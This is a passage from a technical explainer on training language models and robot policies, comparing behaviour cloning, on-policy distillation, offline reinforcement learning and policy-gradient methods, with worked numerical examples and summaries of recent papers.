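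Neither explanation fits that last result well. A large student should be able to represent a much smaller teacher, so misspecification is an unlikely cause. More likely, cloning worked as intended and pulled the strong student towards the weak teacher's level. In the same experiments, the researchers first fine-tuned some students on responses from a specialist teacher with half a billion parameters, then applied on-policy distillation. This fine-tuning lowered the best score by 6.6 points for a student with 3 billion parameters and by 19.4 for one with 14 billion, which was more capable and so had more to lose.

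### Changing the text and the divergence separately

Piskorz and colleagues distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown. They independently varied whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's, and whether it used the forward or reverse KL divergence, testing two learning rates. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The divergence made a bigger difference. Accuracy was 71–73% in every setting with the forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse KL.

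A student trained with the reverse KL learns slowly from tokens it considers very unlikely, and the teacher's text is likely to contain more of these tokens than the student's own text. A language model computes a score for each candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the student gives 0.1% to a token that the teacher gives 90%. The forward KL update raises that token's score in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.899. The reverse KL update is multiplied by the student's own probability, so on the same scale it is only about 0.009.

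Unlike in ordinary SFT, the students in this experiment received the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Much of cloning's usual disadvantage may come from seeing only one sampled token at each position. The reverse KL also had a drawback on the original tasks, where the forward KL brought larger gains in pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

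The two choices are also separate in theory. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, proved that an algorithm can minimise the reverse KL as efficiently from the teacher's text as from the student's, if it sees the teacher's full probabilities. If it sees only the teacher's probability for each token in the text, it can need many more samples of the student's text than of the teacher's. This is because the teacher's text shows which tokens the teacher gives high probability, whereas the student may never write those tokens. These guarantees concern closeness to the teacher, not reward, and they assume that the teacher gives some probability to everything the student might write. They therefore don't contradict the three-answer example, where the teacher never writes the wrong argument.

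Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in common on-policy objectives. If a bad policy often reaches a state that a good policy would handle badly but almost never reaches, the good policy looks worse when judged on the bad policy's text. Training can then keep the bad policy indefinitely. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to states that the policy being evaluated would rarely visit.

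### Forgetting old skills

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown. The SFT responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and were filtered to keep only correct ones. The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

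| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The losses extended to ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

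This pattern is surprising at first because reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL, which favours concentrating on one kind of behaviour. That could make it abandon old skills faster than minimising the forward KL does. Chen and colleagues found that it does when the policy is a single bell curve that has to move from an old task to a new one. By the time the curve covered 90% of the new task, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 70 points under the reverse KL and 64 under the forward KL.

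The result reversed when the policy had two bell curves, one on the old task and one near the new task. The reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new task and left the first almost unchanged. The forward KL moved probability away from the old task, and overlap with that task fell by 12 points. Chen and colleagues consider this setup closer to a real language model, which has many separate skills. But in the same simulation, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

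*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another way the reverse KL can protect old skills. The paper treats the starting model as one of several teachers. Minimising the average forward KL to all of them gives the ordinary average of their probabilities, while minimising the average reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. The reverse KL therefore preserves the starting model's confident knowledge when a new teacher is uncertain, but not when the new teacher is confidently wrong. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer a probability of 99%, and a new teacher with no knowledge of the subject gives it 50%. The forward KL leads to 74.5% and the reverse KL to about 91%. If the new teacher instead gives the correct answer 0.01%, the results are about 50% and 9%.

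To find out which part of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting, Chen and colleagues removed its parts in turn. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. Training with REINFORCE, a simpler method that doesn't compare each answer with its group, also caused little forgetting. But it improved performance on Countdown much less (by 7.5 points for Llama, against 60.4 with GRPO), so there was less change that could have caused forgetting. They concluded that on-policy data are the main reason reinforcement learning causes little forgetting.

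The data need not be strictly on-policy to reduce forgetting. SFT on correct responses from the starting model caused severe forgetting, but generating new responses before each pass through the data nearly eliminated it. SFT on the responses saved from a GRPO run, which resembles maximum likelihood replay, forgot only slightly more than GRPO itself.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a more general account in *RL's Razor*. They found that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. Many policies can solve a task equally well, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting model because it reinforces answers the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains.

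They tested this with a small network that had to label images of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that, for an even image, the starting network gives the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 5% and 5%, and the odd labels the other half. Doubling each even probability gives a perfectly accurate policy whose reverse KL from the starting policy is 0.69. A policy that always answers "0" is equally accurate, but its reverse KL is 3.0.

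Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest accurate labels, and the network forgot even less after SFT on them than after reinforcement learning. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this setting and 71% in language models. SFT on responses from an RL-trained model also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation (0.52) between distance from the starting model and forgetting in their experiments. For instance, a small Llama model trained on MMLU moved further from its starting point with the larger model's responses than with its own (a divergence of 48 against 39), but it forgot less (29 points against 35). Distance therefore helps predict forgetting but can't fully explain it.

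Zhang and colleagues' results support the view that the choice of responses matters more than the algorithm. During training on GSM8K, SFT on responses from the RL-trained teacher lowered MMLU accuracy by at most half a point, about the same as on-policy distillation did. SFT on responses from the outside expert lowered it by more than two points.

Piskorz and colleagues present the strongest challenge to a special role for on-policy data. Whichever model wrote the text, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. Chen and colleagues had also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task. Piskorz and colleagues did not face this trade-off with the forward KL, perhaps because the teacher's full probabilities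 give the student more information than single tokens do. Their students also learned from a teacher in the same model family, whose text may have been fairly probable under the students even before training.

### Does cloning only memorise?

Another common claim is that SFT teaches a model to repeat its training data, while reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to new situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) popularised this claim with tests on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. When the rules or images changed after training, models trained by reinforcement learning adapted much better than models trained by SFT. The study also found that SFT was still necessary before reinforcement learning, to make the model's output format stable enough for the rewards to be useful.

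Later work attributes much of this difference to the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on Countdown and tested them with larger numbers. Models trained with SFT on the RL-trained teacher's responses generalised as well as the teacher, while those trained on the dataset's own solutions did much worse. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

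Reinforcement learning also uses a reward, which distillation does not. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2026) point out that sampling from the model cannot create new information, so it is puzzling that a reward model learned from a dataset should help more than training on the dataset directly. They found most support for the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple checker takes little data to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that such a checker would rate best. This argument applies to training with a learned reward, but on-policy distillation does gain new information from the teacher's probabilities for the student's text.

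In a controlled test by Piskorz and colleagues, Countdown students trained on their own text did generalise better to harder versions of the puzzle, whichever of the two KL divergences was used in training. The advantage did not reliably last after further training with reinforcement learning, so a developer who plans to do that anyway may gain little from the on-policy stage, which takes more compute.

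## Can supervised learning do better than its demonstrators?

The guarantees for cloning compare the clone with its expert, so at best they show that the clone does as well as the expert. A clone can still do better than the people it imitates if they make different mistakes, because training on many examples can average the mistakes out. If the recordings also include rewards, supervised learning can give more weight to those with higher rewards, but the clone may then learn to imitate actions that were followed by high rewards only by luck.

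### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose chess players in one position find the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise spread their choices evenly over six worse moves. A clone trained with log loss learns these probabilities. If it samples from them, it also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always plays the most probable move, it is right every time. This works like taking a vote among the players and needs no reward. It fails if the other 60% of their choices are all the same mistake.

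Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved general versions of both results. Sampling directly from the clone cannot beat the best demonstrator, because the clone's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards. But sampling at a low temperature, which approximates a majority vote, can beat the best demonstrator. To test this, they trained small transformers on the text of online chess games, using only players below a certain rating for each model and never showing the models the board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models limited to players rated below 1000 and below 1300 played at about 1500.

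A third model, with a limit of 1500, did no better than its best demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough, and the moves in that dataset did vary less in common positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions, as one would expect if the model was avoiding blunders. They stress that the improvement comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond human reach.

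The proof treats each decision separately and assumes that the data cover every situation, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier result that random mistakes can make cloning exponentially hard. In that earlier case, one mistake spoiled the rest of the demonstration.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. Each of the 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, but their errors were independent. A language model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at the ordinary temperature, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

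Real people often share misconceptions, but a clone can still do better than each of them if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field, with the other writing the rest. On an even mix of questions, each scores 75%. A clone scores 95%, even when sampled at the ordinary temperature, because most of its training text in each field came from the expert in that field. Abreu and colleagues also studied questions that require combining facts known to different experts, which no single expert could answer.

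Averaging out noise in the demonstrations requires plenty of data. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that cloned policies tend to overfit noisy demonstrations, and describes combining several separately trained policies as a way to reduce overfitting.

Another approach is to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that each demonstrator mixes good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to identify who took each action, and use its predictions to score how likely each action is to be good. They then use the scores to update their estimates of each demonstrator's skill, and repeat the process. An expert has to judge a few examples, because the recordings alone cannot show which kind of behaviour is good. In simulated control tasks, the method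 did about as well as training on only the good data, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was good. But it uses the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning with new rollouts, so it is not purely supervised.

### Three ways to use recorded rewards

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed set of rollouts whose rewards are known. Three methods do this with small changes to behaviour cloning.

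*Filtered cloning* clones only the rollouts with the highest returns. If rewards are 0 or 1, its first training step follows the gradient of the expected return.

*Advantage weighting* keeps all the data but gives better actions more weight in the loss. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected return from that state under the policy $\beta$ that collected the data. The learner has to estimate both from the rollouts. In the version that Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) analyse in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, the resulting policy is

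$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta A(s,a)}$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy favours better actions.

*Return conditioning* gives the policy the rollout's return $g$ as an extra input during training. To use the policy, an engineer enters the return it should achieve. Upside-down reinforcement learning introduced this idea for learners that collect their own data. Decision transformers apply it to fixed data, using a transformer that also receives the earlier part of the episode. *RvS* (2021) describes a wider family of methods in which the extra input can also be a goal, such as a place to reach. With unlimited data, according to Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, the policy becomes

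$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

It therefore favours actions that often came before a return of exactly $g$, which need not be the actions with the highest average return.

### The lottery

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 3, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. The data contain 1,000 one-step episodes, half of them gambles. If the gambles succeed at their expected rate, 500 episodes return 3, 450 return 0 and 50 return 10.

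| Method | Chance of gambling | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 50% | 2.0 |
| Keep only returns of 10, or condition on 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Keep the best half of the episodes | 10% | 2.8 |
| Weight by the exponential of the return | 99% | 1.0 |
| Weight in proportion to the return | 25% | 2.5 |
| Weight by the exponential of the advantage ($\eta = 1$) | 12% | 2.8 |
| Condition on 3 | 0% | 3.0 |

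Cloning only the episodes that returned 10 does worse than plain cloning, because it keeps the 50 winning gambles and discards the 450 losing ones. More data would not change this. Weighting episodes by the exponential of the return has almost the same effect, because one win outweighs about a thousand safe episodes. Weighting by the exponential of the advantage instead avoids the problem, because the advantage averages over luck before the exponential magnifies the difference. Here the advantage is +1 for the safe action and −1 for the gamble.

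*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a similar gambling example and proves that a conditioned policy can reliably achieve a target only if the rollouts that met it in the data were no luckier than the others. The paper's method, ESPER, groups rollouts so that the groups differ in behaviour but not in luck, then conditions the policy on each group's average return. In the lottery, the groups would be the safe episodes and the gambles, with averages of 3 and 1. In Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for a decision transformer.

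### When conditioning on a return succeeds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the expected return falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

under these conditions:

1. From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded rollouts achieve the target return.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action has a usual reward and next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
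3. The target falls by the amount of each reward as the policy collects it.

If the environment is fully deterministic and the target is the best possible return, the policy is optimal. In the lottery, with payoffs divided by ten to fit the theorem, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for the top prize. The bound is then 2.2, which is more than the largest possible return, so it gives no useful guarantee.

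Conditioning on 3 solves the lottery, but an engineer would have to know that 3 is the best achievable average. In other cases no target works. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Both actions then produce the same number of successes in the data, so a policy conditioned on success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, which is better than the 18% in the data but far below the 90% it would achieve by always choosing the first action.

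The first condition can be very hard to meet, even in a deterministic environment. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the data-collecting policy rarely makes the long series of good choices that would reveal the right opening move. For a task of $H$ steps, return conditioning then needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ rollouts, which is ten billion when $H = 20$. Filtered cloning has nearly the same theoretical limits. Its main disadvantage is that it discards poor rollouts, from which a conditioned policy might still learn something useful.

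### Joining the good parts of different rollouts

Suppose the data contain trips from two towns. Trips from town A go either to a dead end or to a junction, where they always turn the wrong way, so they all have a return of 0. Trips from town B go to the same junction, turn the right way and reach the goal, for a return of 1. Together, the trips contain a complete route from A to the goal. But no trip from A has a return of 1, so there is no good trip from A to keep or to condition on. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that return conditioning can fail to join good parts of different rollouts, even with unlimited data.

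Most offline reinforcement-learning algorithms use *dynamic programming*, which works backwards one step at a time. The right turn at the junction is worth 1, so the junction is worth 1, and so is the road that leads there from A. Each step only needs to appear somewhere in the data.

Advantage weighting lies between the two. It can credit the road to the junction if it estimates the junction's value from all the trips through it. However, it estimates the return when the data-collecting policy makes the later decisions, including the bad ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that repeating the improvement several times can greatly increase the return on long tasks when that policy is poor.

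In a simulated navigation task, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks could still join parts of different rollouts. A decision transformer failed because it relied on the whole history, and no history in the data contained the switch from one kind of rollout to the other. A conditioned policy that used only the current state succeeded, but it failed when the data also included rollouts that led away from the route.

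Dynamic programming can be unstable when the data cover few situations. On a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, return conditioning could do better than dynamic programming with only 25 human demonstrations. Dynamic programming's performance recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) suggests that the extra complexity of a decision transformer may not be worthwhile. It compares the decision transformer with filtered cloning on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks where the reward came only at the end. Filtered cloning trained on the best 10% of rollouts for walking and on only the successful ones for the arm.

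| Method | Walking, average score | Robot arm, success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 38.7 | 45% |
| CQL | 40.8 | 30% |
| Decision transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 | 89% |

Filtered cloning won on seven of the nine walking datasets, though many of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. It also trained about three times faster. These environments are nearly deterministic, so the results provide little evidence about tasks like the lottery. Delaying the reward also puts CQL at a disadvantage. Earlier work found that CQL beat decision transformers on the walking tasks with the original step-by-step rewards.

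### When should offline reinforcement learning beat cloning?

Kumar and colleagues compared offline reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning in theory and in experiments. They proved that if all the data come from an optimal expert, no offline method can improve on cloning's worst-case guarantee without further assumptions. Neither kind of method has data on what to do in states the expert never visited.

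Offline reinforcement learning can do better than behaviour cloning on near-expert data if only a few states are critical. A robot arm can approach a cup in many ways, but it has to close its gripper correctly. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that most approaches are good enough, whereas a clone is trained to copy the expert's exact choice everywhere. Along a cliff edge, every state is critical and this advantage disappears. Offline reinforcement learning may also do better if episodes start from different states after training.

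The more surprising claim is that offline reinforcement learning on noisy data can beat cloning on the same amount of expert data. The learner can see from noisy data what happens off the expert's path, provided the data also cover the states an optimal policy visits. Kumar and colleagues derive a bound that grows with $\sqrt{H}$, whereas the bound for cloning grows with $H$. This comparison is weak support for the claim because they assume that no episode can return more than 1, yet at the setting they choose, the value of their bound is itself of order $\sqrt{H}$.

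Their experiments are better evidence. The table gives success rates in percent on three simulated manipulation tasks with equal amounts of data. The expert was a program, and the noisy data included its failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

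CQL's results on expert data depended on careful tuning, which needed no new rollouts. Without that tuning, CQL did about as well as cloning or worse. Even with tuning, CQL did not consistently beat cloning on human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks. It did better at hammering (78% against 71%) but worse at opening a door (79% against 86%).

### Recent results on robots

Cloning remains hard to beat when most of the data are good. *MAC-v2* (2026) describes it as a strong baseline on near-expert robot data, one that offline reinforcement-learning algorithms struggle to improve on.

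In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) tested whether a cloned policy could improve by training on its own rollouts. In simulation, a robot arm had to move a chess king between two named squares. They started with 1,000 demonstrations and added 1,000 rollouts from the clone, about 32% of which succeeded. Training on the demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 29.9%. Adding the successful rollouts gave 32.9%, and three versions of advantage conditioning, which labels actions as good or bad, gave 29.8% to 31.3%. With 1,000 test trials per policy, the margin of error was about three points, so none of these differences is convincing.

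The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Kripner and Straka found that cloning improved from 31.7% with 1,000 demonstrations to 39.7% with about 3,200. At that rate, 320 new expert demonstrations would have added only about two points. In a larger test with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 rollouts, labelling the rollouts as successes or failures gave 46%, against 48% for cloning. But by then the clone had trained on only about half of its demonstrations, so extra data could hardly have helped. They also trained each policy only once.

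The policy did respond to the labels, succeeding 30% of the time when given the label for good actions and 24% when given the label for bad ones. The method was modelled on RECAP, which *π*0.6* (2025) introduced. According to Kripner and Straka, RECAP improved speed and robustness on long real-world tasks. RECAP also used human corrections and an earlier stage of advantage-conditioned training, either of which may explain its better results.

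Other results suggest that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. In *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), a real robot had to flip a plastic bag, put a straw in a cup, and put fruit in a pot and close the lid. Across the three tasks, a cloned policy succeeded in 26 of 90 attempts. After offline training, an existing reinforcement-learning method, EXPO-FT, succeeded in 13, and the paper's own method in 41.

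One likely reason for such differences is that value estimates can be wrong. *AWLS* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a policy directly on these estimates can amplify their errors. It therefore leaves the cloned policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the random noise that the policy turns into actions. *ALIGN* (2026) argues that advantage conditioning works only if the labels are accurate and strongly affect the policy's actions.

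Researchers can also combine dynamic programming with supervised learning. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) links all the rollouts in a graph and searches backwards from success to find the fewest remaining steps from each point. It then clones the actions in groups, weighting each group according to how much closer it brought the robot to success. The search can join parts of different rollouts, as in the example of the two towns, and needs no learned value estimates. After a few rounds of new rollouts and retraining, the policies reached 91% success on four precise tasks. But people intervened during some of the rollouts, so part of the improvement may have come from their corrections.

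## When is a reinforcement-learning update also a supervised update?

When rewards are 0 or 1, filtered cloning follows the gradient of the expected return on its first step, and it continues to do so if the policy generates new responses before every step. Reinforcement learning and supervised learning on the correct responses then move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size. Most practical algorithms break this equivalence, for example by reusing old responses or giving hard prompts extra weight.

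### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected return fastest. A checker that marks an answer wrong gives no hint of which change to the model's weights would have made it right. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by differentiating the policy's probabilities instead of the reward. If $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the expected return is

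$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the gradient from one fact of calculus:

1. The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x)$.
2. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi$ equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$.
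3. After this substitution, each term contains the factor $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the sum is an average over responses the policy itself writes:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The learner can estimate this by sampling $N$ responses and averaging. The factor $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which we call the response's cloning gradient, is the direction in which log-loss training on $y$ moves the model. REINFORCE takes a supervised step on each of the policy's own responses, scaled by that response's reward. The derivation also works for whole rollouts in an environment, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and so drop out of the gradient.

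### One prompt with three responses

If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the incorrect ones vanish from the average. Let $p$ be the success rate, the probability that the policy's response is correct. Then

$$\nabla J = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

The expectation on the right is the filtered-cloning gradient. With these rewards, $J$ equals the success rate $p$, so filtered cloning follows $\nabla p / p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$. Davis and Recht therefore describe it as gradient ascent on the logarithm of the success rate. For a single prompt, the gradients of $p$ and $\log p$ point in the same direction, because $\log p$ increases with $p$.

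Suppose a policy chooses among three responses with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and only the first is correct. Each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Cloning gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | (0.8, −0.3, −0.5) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5) |
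| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | (−0.2, −0.3, 0.5) |

Filtered cloning trains only on the first response, so its gradient is (0.8, −0.3, −0.5). The policy gradient is 0.2 times this, or (0.16, −0.06, −0.10). The two updates would be identical if the policy gradient used a learning rate five times higher.

If the policy clones all its fresh responses without a filter, the expected gradient is zero. Multiplying each row of the table by its probability and adding the rows gives (0, 0, 0). In general, $\sum_y \pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \sum_y\nabla\pi$, and this is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The filter therefore supplies the entire learning signal. (Replaying another model's rollouts is different, because the learner is then not their source.)

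Even when the updates average to zero, each batch still moves the model in a random direction, and these steps can make it worse. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a language model on counting problems with rewards decided by coin toss. The model's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, though this was a single run.

Because of the cancellation, the two incorrect responses together contribute exactly the opposite of the correct one, so pushing the model away from its mistakes has the same expected effect as pulling it towards its successes. For the same reason, subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can make individual steps much less noisy. If all cloning gradients are about equally long and the success rate is 90%, subtracting 0.9 from each reward cuts the average squared length of a one-sample step by a factor of ten.

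### Several prompts

With more than one prompt, the result depends on how the engineer combines the correct responses. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no question A correctly 50% of the time and yes-or-no question B correctly 10% of the time. Increasing a parameter $\theta$ makes the right answer to A more likely and the right answer to B less likely.

| Gradient with respect to $\theta$ | Question A | Question B | Average |
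|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Filtered cloning | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

The policy gradient raises $\theta$, while filtered cloning with equal weight on each question lowers it. The policy gradient multiplies each question's cloning gradient by the success rate on that question, so B gets less weight.

Pooling the correct responses removes the disagreement. From 100 samples per question, the engineer would keep about 50 for A and 10 for B, and the average cloning gradient over those 60 is 0.27. This has the same sign as the policy gradient and is about 3.3 times as large, because the overall success rate is 30% and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence for this pooled version in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. The drawback is that easy prompts dominate the data. In one of Chaudhry's datasets, about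 a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) changes the reinforcement-learning objective instead. Its method, MaxRL, maximises the average of $\log p$ over prompts, which multiplies each prompt's policy gradient by $1/p$. In the example, 0.25 divided by 0.5 is 0.5, and −0.09 divided by 0.1 is −0.9, so MaxRL exactly matches equally weighted filtered cloning.

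The change to the algorithm is small. REINFORCE adds up the cloning gradients of the correct responses and divides by the number of samples $N$, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of correct ones. A prompt with no correct sample contributes nothing, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the expected weight on the prompt's policy gradient is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

With one sample this is 1, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and it approaches $1/p$ as $N$ grows. More samples therefore change what MaxRL optimises, while in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise. Tajwar and colleagues show that the objective for $N$ samples is

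$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\text{pass@}k$$

so it gives credit for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. The next table gives the weight for prompts of different difficulty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and its column assumes a large number of samples.

| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
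| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

According to Davis and Recht, GRPO's objective is close to the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, so GRPO gives as much extra weight to very easy prompts as to very hard ones.

Researchers disagree about whether to maximise the success rate or its logarithm. Tajwar and colleagues call the logarithm the principled objective because supervised classifiers already maximise the log probability of the correct label. A few months earlier, Davis and Recht had argued that this interpretation fails when a prompt has many correct responses, and they saw no reason to prefer the logarithm. A model that answered every prompt correctly would be optimal under both objectives.

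That argument is about where perfect training ends, and Davis and Recht accept that the choice may affect how training gets there. The effect was large in Tajwar and colleagues' maze experiment, where MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than a policy-gradient method that used 128 samples but not the extra weight. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO, and it was 2.3 to 19.2 times more efficient than GRPO when a perfect checker could select the correct answer from many attempts.

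### Where the match breaks down

The identity requires responses from the current policy. Suppose they come from another policy $q$, such as an earlier version of the model or the same model with a hint in its prompt. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the update then follows the policy gradient for a different reward,

$$\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\;r(y)$$

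In their example, the policy writes two correct responses with probabilities of 1% and 4%, and hints change these to 10% and 2%. This raises the share of correct responses in the training batch from 5% to 12%. But the effective rewards are 10 and 0.5, so the update weights the first response 20 times as heavily as the second, although the checker scores them equally. This can help by teaching the model a solution it rarely finds, but it can also steer training towards worse responses. In one of Kim and Barke's simulations, $q$ favoured responses with a reward of 0.5 over responses with a reward of 1, and training got stuck at 0.5.

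Multiplying each response's contribution by $\pi/q$ restores the true gradient on average but adds far more noise. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If $\pi$ gives every token 1.01 times the probability that $q$ does, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000, and that one response can dominate the batch.

Taking many steps on one batch causes the same problem, because the batch is out of date after the first step. Those steps also move the policy toward a fixed target, the distribution of correct samples in the batch. If the first two responses in the three-response example were both correct, training to convergence on a large batch would give them probabilities of 40% and 60%, their shares of the correct samples. The policy gradient, however, is zero for any mixture of the two, because every such mixture is always correct.

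When rewards are graded, the policy gradient no longer matches the update from cloning filtered responses, but it can still be written as a supervised update. Suppose the three responses earn 1, 0.5 and 0. The policy gradient is (0.13, 0.045, −0.175), which is largest for the first response. Keeping every response with a positive reward and cloning them equally gives (0.2, 0.3, −0.5), which is largest for the second response because it is more common than the first. Weighting the log loss by the reward gives the policy gradient again.

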